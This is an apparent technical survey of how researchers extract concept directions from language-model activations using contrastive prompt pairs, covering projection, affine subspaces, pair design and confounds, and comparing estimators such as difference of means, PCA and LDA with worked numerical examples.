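# Projecting Language Model Activations onto Subspaces Found from Contrastive Prompts

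## Activations, directions and projection

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities using long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. In a contrastive method, a researcher looks for the part of the activations that corresponds to one concept. The researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, such as an honest answer and a dishonest one, and compares the activations to obtain a small set of directions. Projecting an activation onto those directions means computing the part of it that lies along them. The researcher can then monitor, delete or enlarge that part while the model runs, without retraining the model.

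### The residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer turns the word into an identification number, say 1777, and a lookup table turns that number into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, which typically don't change how many numbers it contains. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately.

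Each of these parts takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, the stream equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

Every token has such a vector at every layer, so anyone who records an activation has to specify the layer and token position. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write hₜ⁽ˡ⁾ for the vector at layer l and token position t; plain h is enough when both are clear. A 20-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 640 of these vectors. Each contains 1,600 numbers in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and up to tens of thousands in large models. Because attention carries information forward, the vector at the last token can reflect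 the whole prompt, while a vector near the beginning can reflect only the tokens up to that point.

The individual numbers in the vector mean little by themselves. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, as long as every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. The architecture therefore gives no reason to interpret the 417th number, for example, as a unit. A rotation preserves the geometry of the directions, including the angles between them and the flat regions that several directions span together. The model's components also work on such regions. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention part, often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time. What it adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

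*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why adding a vector to the stream can have complicated effects, even though the stream is a sum. Suppose someone adds a vector v at layer 10. Every later layer then computes on an altered input, and those computations include non-linear functions and a rescaling step. By layer 20 the stream has changed by v plus many knock-on changes, which no simple function of v predicts. Additive changes do often work in practice, and the note suggests that training may favour solutions in which they work. But this is an experimental finding about particular models and concepts, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

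### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to look for directions at all. It goes back to the word vectors of the early 2010s, when researchers noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed displacement stood for gender. The pattern was less general than the famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on the original tests but under 30% on a larger collection.

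For language models, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a compact formal version. If a text involves concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept has its own vector cᵢ, then the activation is their sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

In this picture, a vector's direction identifies a concept and its length gives the concept's strength. Braun therefore splits an activation into a multiple of the concept direction and a remainder at right angles to it, and treats the multiple as a continuous measure of how strongly the concept is present.

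There is good support for the claim that models represent some concepts as single directions, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. They do not represent every concept this way. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), for example, found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The claim about "some" concepts is very hard to disprove, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linearity should name the model, the place in the model, the exact concept and the data. They cite a case that shows how much the wording of the concept matters. Researchers had trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activation, on a small model of the board game Othello. The probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62% to 75%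 accuracy, but reached 99% when the categories were "my" stones and "your" stones.

Lee and colleagues note that the main mathematical results about linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model's output, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch, so work with middle-layer directions relies on experiments and has less theoretical support than papers sometimes imply.

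A model must also represent far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, and in a space of d dimensions at most d directions can all be at right angles to one another. The usual explanation for how it does this is superposition, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises as packing extra features into overlapping, non-orthogonal directions. This overlap makes it harder to isolate one concept.

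### Where contrastive extraction came from

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's at a chosen layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient, and added the result to the residual stream while the model processed a different prompt. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned the topic, compared with about 2% without the vector.

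Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider programme in *Representation Engineering*, which covered both reading and controlling a model's representations. They typically used between 5 and 128 examples and tested the resulting directions on honesty, emotion, power-seeking and much else. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) then introduced contrastive activation addition in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, which first appeared in December 2023 but is usually dated to 2024 in later work. They averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of multiple-choice questions, using pairs of prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. Averaging was meant to cancel the peculiarities of individual pairs, and producing a vector took under five minutes on one graphics processor. The models in these papers are long out of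 date and there are now more ways to estimate a direction, but subtraction is still central to the method.

### Subspaces and the projector

A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its rank k is the number of independent directions in it. To compute with one, write k directions as the columns of a matrix W that has d rows, one for each number in the activation. The columns should be orthonormal: each has length one and each is at right angles to the others, or in symbols WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged and I is the identity matrix. The projector is then

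P = WWᵀ

Multiplying an activation h by Wᵀ gives k coordinates, one for each direction. Multiplying those coordinates by W gives a vector of the same dimension as h. This vector is the point in the subspace nearest to h, so projecting it again leaves it unchanged.

For example, let the activation be h = (3, 1, 2) and the direction be w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The direction has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The coordinate of h along w is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6. Multiplying w by 2.6 gives the component (1.56, 2.08, 0), and subtracting that from h leaves the remainder (1.44, −1.08, 2). The remainder is at right angles to w because 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 0.

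Four different operations use these quantities, and the literature sometimes calls more than one of them "projection".

| Operation | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Read the coordinates | Wᵀh | 2.6 |
| Keep only the component | Ph | (1.56, 2.08, 0) |
| Remove the component | h − Ph | (1.44, −1.08, 2) |
| Add a vector in the subspace | h + Wa | (4.2, 2.6, 2) for a = 2 |

Reading does not change the model's computation, so it suits monitoring. Keeping only Ph discards the rest of the activation, which in a real model is nearly all the dimensions, so it is useful mainly for analysis. Removal sets the coordinate to zero, whatever its starting value. Addition shifts the coordinate by a fixed amount. In the example, adding 2 moves it from 2.6 to 4.6, and would move a coordinate of −2 to 0. Removing the component and then adding the desired amount sets the coordinate to a chosen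 value. Addition and removal both leave the part of h perpendicular to the subspace unchanged, though they do affect the later layers.

Length often causes confusion. The difference between two activations seldom has length one. To read coordinates or remove a component, one first divides the difference by its length, but in steering the length partly determines how strong the intervention is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses a well-known study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues as its example. That study added a difference of means at its full length in one experiment and used only its direction in another, then reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Both experiments worked, but they support somewhat different claims.

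Yao and colleagues also distinguish a vector used to read a concept from one used to change it. Suppose the first number in every activation is multiplied by ten. The first entry of a displacement between two activations then becomes ten times larger, while a probe's first weight must become ten times smaller to give the same reading. The two vectors therefore rescale in opposite ways, although both are stored as lists of numbers. The projector uses the same W to read and to write, which assumes that one set of directions can do both, a reasonable starting assumption that can be wrong.

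With more than one direction, the choice of columns in W is partly arbitrary, because rotating them within the subspace changes the coordinates but not P. Finding a rank-three subspace therefore does not identify three concepts, and a researcher needs further evidence before naming any single column.

### Linear and affine subspaces

Everything so far assumes that the subspace passes through the origin, the vector whose entries are all zero. Removing a component sets the corresponding coordinate of the activation to zero, and calling this "removing the concept" assumes that zero means the concept is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) object in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that nothing supports this assumption. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and models ordinarily show most behaviours to some degree.

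An affine subspace avoids the problem by adding a fixed vector b, the offset. It consists of all points Wq + b, where q is any list of k coordinates, and a linear subspace is the case b = 0. One sensible choice for b is the mean activation on examples without the concept. The coordinates become Wᵀ(h − b), which measure departure from that reference point, and removal becomes

h − Ph + Pb

This replaces h's component along w with the reference point's. If b = (2, 1, 5) in the example, its coordinate along w is 2.0, which is 0.6 below h's. Affine removal therefore gives (2.64, 0.52, 2), whereas linear removal gave (1.44, −1.08, 2). Linear removal set the coordinate to 0, which is 2.0 below the reference and may be a level the model never produces on ordinary text.

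The offset matters in practice. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals, countries and years in four models. Affine subspaces steered the models more reliably than single directions or linear subspaces did, mostly because of the offset rather than the choice of directions. They set b to the mean of examples that contain the concept because they wanted the models to produce it, so the right reference point depends on the purpose.

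### Three questions to ask of a subspace

The formulas work for any W, including one filled with random directions, so computing a projector doesn't show that its subspace contains the concept. Appapogu and colleagues use "completeness" for the requirement that everything the activation holds about the concept be recoverable from the subspace. A subspace for animals is incomplete if only mammals can be recovered from it, and so is a single direction for a concept that occupies two.

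A direction found from contrastive prompts may also capture differences other than the intended one. If the honest prompts in a set of pairs all happen to be shorter, the direction will reflect length as well as honesty. Overlap between concepts can cause a similar problem even when the pairs differ only in the intended concept. If a second concept has a direction u of length one, and the dot product of u and w is 0.3, then adding 2w to an activation also raises its coordinate along u by 0.6. Braun cites a case from Zou and colleagues in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

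Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a linear probe can recover the concept from the activation, from its use, meaning that later layers depend on it to produce the output. A probe can recover information that has no effect on what the model writes. Zou and colleagues proposed four kinds of test that bear on this difference. Correlation tests measure only whether the reading predicts the concept. In manipulation tests, researchers change the component and check whether behaviour changes. In termination tests, they remove it to see whether it is necessary for the behaviour, and in recovery tests, they put it back after a complete removal to see whether it is enough to restore what was lost.

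## Writing the contrastive pairs and recording activations

The choice of contrastive prompts determines which differences can affect a concept direction. If the same unintended difference accompanies the concept in every pair, no calculation on those pairs alone can separate it from the concept. Researchers therefore do much of the work before any mathematics, when they write the prompts and choose which activations to record.

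### Designs for the prompts

One design gives the model the same task under opposite instructions. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) builds each pair by putting a single prompt through one shared template, once to express a behaviour and once to suppress it. A pair for honesty might ask the model to describe a product "truthfully" and then "deceptively", with every other word the same. Published pairs often differ in more than the target behaviour. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went", which also changes the medium and the reader. A more controlled pair would request the same email to the same colleague, once in formal and once in casual language.

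Another design keeps the question fixed and appends opposite answers, as contrastive activation addition does. One question in Braun's data offers a choice between $100 after a week, as option A, and $10 now, as option B. To find a direction for impatience, Braun ends one copy with "(B" and the other with "(A". The activations in the two runs are identical before the letter. Braun also tried adding opposite instructions and worked examples, in seven combinations.

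The choice of words matters even when the two prompts in a pair differ by only a few. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) gives "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings" as a typical contrastive pair. Both sentences mention weddings, so subtracting their activations may cancel much of the topic and leave the negation. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) instead changes words inside a guessing game. The model has to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", which suggest a bank, or "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggest a treasury. The shared clues keep the subject the same, while the others distinguish the two words.

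Some concepts have no natural opposite text, and researchers then compare unpaired sets. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which subtracts the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. If those examples make up a fraction p of the dataset, and μ₊, μ₋ and μ are the means of the positive examples, the remaining examples and the whole dataset, then

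μ₊ − μ = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

With p = 0.2, the shortcut gives a vector that points the same way as the ordinary difference of means but is 80% as long. It therefore leaves in every confound that subtracting the mean of the remaining examples would leave in.

Wybitul and colleagues took the activation for a single word, such as "Jupiter", and subtracted the mean activation for 100 baseline words, including "gondola" and "knowledge". They chose this method to keep the quirks of handwritten pairs out of the result. Subtracting the mean removes what words have in common, but the remainder can still include features that Jupiter shares with other planets or proper names. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) contrasted about three to eight sentences per concept, in Chinese and English, with ten neutral ones. Some of its sentences describe the concept without naming it, for example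 "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" for Paris, which makes the direction less dependent on one word.

### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

Suppose there are n pairs, with activations hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for pair i. To a first approximation, the mean paired difference has three parts:

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) = c + b + e

Here c is the contribution of the concept, b is the contribution of everything else that differs systematically between the sides, and e is the average of accidental differences. Whatever both sides share, such as the question or the template, cancels. More pairs shrink e but don't change b. The formula assumes that contributions add up, which is only roughly true inside a network, so a shared topic can fail to cancel completely if it interacts with the concept.

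As Braun points out, the mean of the paired differences equals the difference of the means, so the resulting vector does not depend on which positive is paired with which negative. Pairing is still useful because it makes both sides cover the same questions and gives a separate difference for each pair that a researcher can inspect.

The answer letter can contribute to b. Suppose the impatient option is B in a fraction p of the questions and A in the rest. If a and b′ are the contributions of the letters A and B, the average difference contains the term (2p − 1)(b′ − a). This is zero when p is one half, but when p is 70%, the vector contains 0.4 of the full letter difference. Swapping the order of the options in half the questions removes this term. Topic and length can also contribute to b. For example, if the honest texts are mostly about science and the dishonest ones mostly about sales,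 the direction will partly distinguish science from sales.

The two sides of a contrastive pair can differ systematically in ways that aren't visible in the text. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 80 question-answer pairs in which the model already assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, and 80 in which it assigned a higher probability to the wrong one. Within each group, they subtracted the activations for the wrong answers from those for the correct answers and averaged the differences. Although both groups were labelled the same way, the two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions when plotted in two dimensions. This happened in two models on three datasets. The plot shows the directions in which the combined data vary most, so it may exaggerate how opposed the vectors are in the full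 space.

Yu and colleagues trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model assigned a higher probability. On new science questions, the probe's top-ranked answer was still correct 78% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B. This further supports the explanation that a direction found from correct and wrong answers may partly represent the probability the model already assigns to each answer.

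### Which token, which layer and how many pairs

Most researchers record the activation at the last token, which can reflect the whole prompt. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tried averaging over all the prompt's tokens but stopped after unpromising early results. When the prompt ends with an answer letter, Braun records the activation at that letter, just before the model predicts the closing bracket. Without an appended answer, Braun records the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its reply. If both prompts end in the same token, any difference between their activations there must come from earlier text through attention. Activations recorded at an answer letter also differ partly because one letter is "A" and the other is "B".

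The last token is a poor choice in very early layers, because attention has not yet moved much information to it. Wybitul and colleagues worked from layer 1 upwards, so they recorded activations at the concept word's own tokens and averaged them when a word had several.

For steering, the middle layers usually work best. Cui and Chen searched layers 8 to 25 and found the best results around layer 14 in models with 32 layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Wang and colleagues report using layers 13 and 14 for behaviours and layer 11 for word meanings, although their appendix puts the peak for word meanings at layer 9. Both teams chose the layer by steering performance on examples separate from the final test, so the choice does not inflate the test score. Another option is to rank layers by conceptor quota, a measure of how much of the activation space a set of activations occupies.

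Braun measured how many pairs a stable vector needs. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size. Braun compared each subset's vector with the reference using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most behaviours the similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and Braun settled on 250 pairs. These similarities are somewhat inflated because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

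A rough formula explains the pattern. If the accidental part of a single difference is r times as long as the systematic part, c + b, the expected cosine similarity between the average and the systematic part is about

1 / √(1 + r²/n)

For r = 5, the similarity is 0.20 with one pair, 0.89 with 100 and 0.97 with 400. However, the average converges on c + b rather than c, so a vector contaminated by length becomes just as stable as a clean one.

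Papers use widely different amounts of data. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses 700 to 1,000 pairs for each of seven tasks. Cui and Chen varied the training set from 12 to 2,400 questions and found that accuracy generally rose with more data, but only moderately.

| Source | Token recorded | Layer | Examples for one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Appended answer letter | 13 of 32 | 250 pairs |
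| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Last prompt token | The layer to be steered | About 50 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Last token of the clue prompt | 11 of 32 or 8 of 28, by model | About 130 pairs |
| Cui and Chen | Last token | 14 or 16 of 32 recommended | Up to 2,400 training questions |
| Wybitul and colleagues | The concept word's own tokens | Seven layers, from 1 to 30 of 34 | 1 word against 100 |

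### Generating pairs automatically

Writing hundreds of careful pairs by hand is slow, and AutoLexSteer, from September 2026, automates this for word meanings. Wang and colleagues chose 15 common nouns as targets and found related words for each in WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each target and related word, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists, with two or three clues that fit both words and four or five that fit only one.

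Four filters then cut the 500 pairs to about 130:

- Fixed rules reject clues that give away the answer, near-synonyms and empty words such as "thing". They also reject pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the two lists belong to the same domain, suggest the right words and match in style.
- A linear probe tests whether the steered model's own activations distinguish the two sides. It must reach an AUC of 0.70, where AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.
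- A final step merges near-duplicates.

GPT-4o scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for how far it had shifted towards the target word. On sentences that already suited the target, the full method averaged 1.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.43 for a vector built from the model's input word vectors. Removing the probe filter lowered the score most, to 0.84. The score was 1.11 without GPT-4o's check, 1.18 without the fixed rules and 1.26 without the merging step. The probe filter tests only whether the two sides are separable, so a consistent difference in style would pass as easily as a difference in meaning. The rules and GPT-4o's check have to catch such confounds.

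The choice of negative word also affected the vector, so one from "treasury" to "bank" was quite different from one from "lender" to "bank". In the cases that Wang and colleagues plotted, vectors towards the same target, built against different related words, had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging five such vectors raised the score from 1.28 to 1.46.

The team also applied the clue format to refusal and honesty, choosing the contrasting words by hand. The clue method scored 1.66 for refusal on harmful requests, compared with 1.36 for contrastive activation addition, and caused less unwanted refusal on harmless ones (0.28 compared with 0.58). The honesty results were similar. The clue method averaged three vectors, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt format. GPT-4o also wrote, filtered and judged the material, although its verdicts on 200 word-steering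 examples matched the human majority 87% of the time.

Painless Activation Steering needs only a dataset with labelled answers. Cui and Chen run the model on the training questions, mark its answers and build the prompts from the results. They illustrate this with two questions. The model correctly answers that a tiger's fur is orange, but wrongly gives London as the capital of France. Their method has three variants:

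| Variant | Positive prompt | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full questions | Tiger question with all its options | France question with all its options |
| All chosen answers | Tiger question and "Orange" | France question and "London" |
| Wrong answers only | France question and "Paris" | France question and "London" |

Only the last variant produces matched pairs. The other two compare different questions, so topic and difficulty can enter the vector.

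Cui and Chen tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 18 tasks. The wrong-answers variant raised accuracy on ten social-bias tasks by an average of 10.1 percentage points. On two alignment tasks, which tested truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the full-question variant produced the largest gain, 34.8 points. This is surprising because its prompts contain no chosen answer. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's sycophancy baselines and gains add up to more than 100% for every model. On knowledge and reasoning tasks, one model improved by about 3 to 7 points, while the other two showed little or no consistent gain.

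The findings of Yu and colleagues raise the possibility that the vector from the wrong-answers variant partly represents "the answer the model does not favour", because the model preferred the wrong answer in every pair. That alone would be unlikely to help on tasks where the model is already right more often than not, as it was on most of the bias tasks. The gains therefore suggest that the vector also captured something about the errors themselves. Adding pairs from questions that the model answered correctly would help to separate the two explanations.

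### A flawed set of pairs and its repair

Suppose a researcher wants to find a direction for honesty. In the prompt, a manager asks whether a report is finished when its last section is still unchecked. The honest reply is "No, I'm afraid I still need to go through the last section and check all of the figures." The dishonest reply is "Yes, all done." If every pair follows this pattern, the honest reply is always longer.

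For example, activations might have three coordinates that stand for honesty, length and topic. One honest answer gives (1, 3, 5) and its dishonest counterpart gives (−1, 1, 5). Another pair, on a different topic, gives (1, 4, −2) and (−1, 2, −2). Both differences are (2, 2, 0), so subtracting removes topic but not length. The resulting direction, scaled to unit norm, is (0.71, 0.71, 0).

Along this direction, a long lie at (−1, 4, 0) gets a reading of 2.1, while a short truth at (1, 1, 0) gets 1.4, so the lie appears more honest. Steering along the direction would also tend to make answers longer, which someone might mistake for greater honesty.

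One fix is to match the lengths within each pair. The replies could become "No, I still have the last section to check" and "Yes, I have already checked the whole last section". The length difference is then close to zero, and the paired difference becomes (2, 0, 0). Another option is to keep the uneven pairs and add an equal number in which the lie is longer by the same amount. The added pairs have differences of (2, −2, 0), so the average over all pairs is again (2, 0, 0). Matching is usually better because balancing leaves a large length difference in every pair and cancels it only in the average.

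Even in the repaired replies, the honest one always begins with "No". The researcher can fix this by adding pairs in which the manager asks whether any work remains, so that the honest answer begins with "Yes".

### Checks before extraction

Researchers can detect several of these problems before computing a direction. The simplest check, which doesn't require running the language model, is to train a small classifier to predict which side of its pair each prompt belongs to, using features that should be irrelevant, such as word count, punctuation, answer letter and opening word. The classifier should do no better than chance on pairs left out of its training. Its inputs should exclude the words that express the concept, since those are supposed to differ.

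Printing the exact token at the recorded position on both sides of a pair also helps, because small differences in wording can change how the tokenizer splits a text, and an error of one position would compare unrelated tokens. For appended answers, the researcher can record the probability the model assigns to each answer, then check whether the answer on the positive side is the more probable one in about half of the pairs.

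Inspecting each pair's activation difference before averaging is useful because a pair whose difference points away from the others may contain a wrong label or an ambiguous question. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* recomputes the paired differences and compares their mean with the stored direction. Low agreement can reveal a wrong layer, template or file, but this check would not detect a confounded set of pairs.

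Finally, some pairs should stay out of extraction for testing. The split should be by question, with both halves of a pair and any rewordings on the same side. Otherwise a direction could score well on the test pairs because it encodes details of the questions.

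## Extracting a single direction

After recording activations for both sides of every pair, a researcher reduces them to one concept direction. Researchers commonly use four estimators. Difference of means subtracts one side's average from the other's, and PCA finds the axis along which the paired differences are largest. Logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) find the direction that best separates the two sides. These estimators can produce very different directions from the same data, and a direction that detects a concept well may not be effective for steering the model.

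### The four estimators

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations of the positive and negative examples, and let dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ be the paired difference for pair i. The difference of means is

m = μ₊ − μ₋

It needs no tuning and works on unpaired sets. With matched pairs it equals the average of the dᵢ.

PCA of paired differences finds the unit vector u that maximises the average squared coordinate, (1/n) Σ (uᵀdᵢ)². The solution is the top eigenvector of S = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the top one is stretched most. Zou and colleagues normalise the differences first, which limits the influence of a few very large ones.

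Since u and −u give the same squared coordinates, PCA finds an axis but doesn't determine which end is positive. The library described in *EasySteer* (2025) projects both sets of activations onto u and reverses u if the positive examples have the lower average projection.

Logistic regression gives each activation h a probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀh − c)) of being positive. It then chooses the weights w and the constant c to minimise

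−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here N is the number of activations, y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, λ sets a penalty on large weights, and w is the direction. w has no closed formula, so a computer improves it in small steps, often starting from zero. Im and Li show that the first step goes roughly along m. At w = 0 and c = 0, every p is one half, and with equal numbers of positive and negative examples the gradient is −m/4. Later steps turn away from m to account for how activations vary within each group.

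LDA takes account of that variation in a single formula. Let Σ be the average of the two sides' covariance matrices, each computed around its own mean. The direction is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹m

With a few hundred activations in thousands of dimensions, Σ has no inverse. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* describes the usual remedy of replacing Σ with Σ + γI for some positive γ. When γ is very large, γI is much larger than Σ and the direction approaches that of m. The penalty λ in logistic regression has a similar effect, so both γ and λ control how far the direction can depart from the difference of means.

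| Estimator | Direction | What it maximises | Needs pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | m | (wᵀm)² / wᵀw | No |
| PCA of differences, uncentred | Top eigenvector of S | wᵀSw / wᵀw | Yes |
| Logistic regression | No closed formula | Probability of the labels, less a penalty | No |
| LDA, regularised | (Σ + γI)⁻¹m | (wᵀm)² / wᵀ(Σ + γI)w | No |

### How PCA relates to the difference of means

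Each paired difference can be written as the mean plus a deviation, dᵢ = m + eᵢ, where the deviations average to zero. Multiplying out gives

dᵢdᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + meᵢᵀ + eᵢmᵀ + eᵢeᵢᵀ

Averaging over the pairs removes the two middle terms. The last term becomes the covariance matrix of the differences, so

S = cov(d) + mmᵀ

The difference of means, m, is the average (first moment) of the paired differences, and S is their second moment. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, uses this relation to explain when the two estimators agree. Along a unit vector u, PCA maximises the variance of the differences plus (uᵀm)². If m is long compared with the variation between pairs, the second term dominates and PCA returns nearly the direction of m. If the differences vary a great deal in some other direction, PCA returns that direction instead.

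For example, let the first coordinate be the concept and the second be the length of the reply. Suppose the honest reply is much longer in some pairs and much shorter in others, so that length averages out. Let cov(d) = diag(0.25, 4), a matrix with those two variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let m = (1, 0). Then

S = diag(0.25 + 1, 4) = diag(1.25, 4)

The top eigenvector is (0, 1), at right angles to the concept. The difference of means still points along (1, 0). If the concept had a larger effect, with m = (3, 0), then S = diag(9.25, 4) and PCA would return (1, 0) as well. The top eigenvector changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0) when the length of m passes √3.75 ≈ 1.94.

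Adding more pairs would not fix the failure, because S converges to the same matrix. Checking the sign doesn't help either. The two sides have the same average reply length, so the choice between (0, 1) and (0, −1) is random.

A related weakness of the difference of means is that large responses in single pairs can cancel, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), a paper on steering in particle physics, points out. In the example, m correctly shows no average effect of length, but it doesn't show that length varies enormously from pair to pair.

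### Centring and random signs

PCA software usually subtracts the mean of its input first, which removes m when the input is paired differences. The remaining vectors are the deviations eᵢ, and their second moment is cov(d) alone. In the example, centred PCA returns (0, 1) whether m is (1, 0), (3, 0) or (300, 0). If every pair had the same difference, which is the ideal case for finding a direction, the centred differences would all be zero and PCA could not identify a direction.

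One way round this is to flip signs at random. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, multiply each paired difference by bᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, before they run PCA. The flipped differences average to nearly zero, so centring subtracts almost nothing. Their second moment does not change, because

(bᵢdᵢ)(bᵢdᵢ)ᵀ = bᵢ²dᵢdᵢᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ

With random signs, software that centres the data therefore computes the uncentred result. This doesn't fix the example with m = (1, 0), where the uncentred result is wrong.

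*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a fixed version of the same idea to find a direction for how succinctly a model reasons. It reverses half of 4,000 paired differences, applies PCA to all of them, and chooses the sign that gives the unreversed half a positive average score. It uses another 2,000 pairs to test whether the direction separates reversed differences from unreversed ones.

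*EasySteer* can also subtract each pair's midpoint from both of its members. This leaves dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2, whose mean is zero and whose second moment is S/4, so the eigenvectors are the same as those from uncentred PCA of the differences. The library's other option passes the raw differences to PCA, which would remove the mean difference m if the PCA routine centres them. Two papers that both report "PCA of differences" may therefore have computed quite different directions.

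### Separating the classes and moving between them

The difference of means is the direction along which the two classes' average activations are farthest apart. *Selective Steering* (2026) says it "maximally separates the two classes", but this is generally false of separation relative to the spread of the activations, which is the right measure for detection.

Suppose both sides have the covariance matrix

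Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

and m = (1, 0). The second coordinate has the same average on both sides, but it rises and falls with the first. The LDA direction is

Σ⁻¹m ∝ (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) at length one

A natural measure of separation along a direction is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation. This is 1/1 = 1 for m and √(mᵀΣ⁻¹m) = √(1/0.36) = 1.67 for the LDA direction. If the activations follow a normal distribution, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.76 and 0.88. LDA does better because it uses the second coordinate to estimate the noise in the first. When both coordinates are high, the first is probably high for reasons unrelated to the concept, so LDA subtracts some of the second.

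Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. Adding m to every negative activation moves the negative cloud exactly onto the positive one, because the two have the same shape. Moving the first coordinate by the same amount along the LDA direction requires adding (1, −0.8), which also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8, a shift the positive examples don't show. The negative weight helped cancel noise when reading the activation, but that is no reason to lower the second coordinate when steering.

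Im and Li give a more general argument for the difference of means. They look for the single vector v that minimises the average squared distance ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖² between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = m for any distributions whose averages exist. The squared distance weights errors equally in every direction, but a model's later layers may respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so the vector that is closest on average need not change behaviour most.

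### Which direction steers best

Im and Li tested the theory on seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. They then measured the result on separate test questions with two answer options. The figures below are averages over the seven behaviours.

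| Vector | Probability of the target answer, steering towards it | Accuracy, steering towards it | Probability of the target answer, steering away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 71% | 75% | 23% |
| PCA of paired differences | 53% | 53% | 42% |
| PCA of all activations | 53% | 53% | 45% |
| Classifier | 56% | 57% | 33% |

The difference of means worked best for steering both towards and away from every behaviour. The PCA vectors sometimes had almost no effect. For refusal, steering with PCA of differences gave the target answer a probability of 64% when steering towards it and 63% when steering away.

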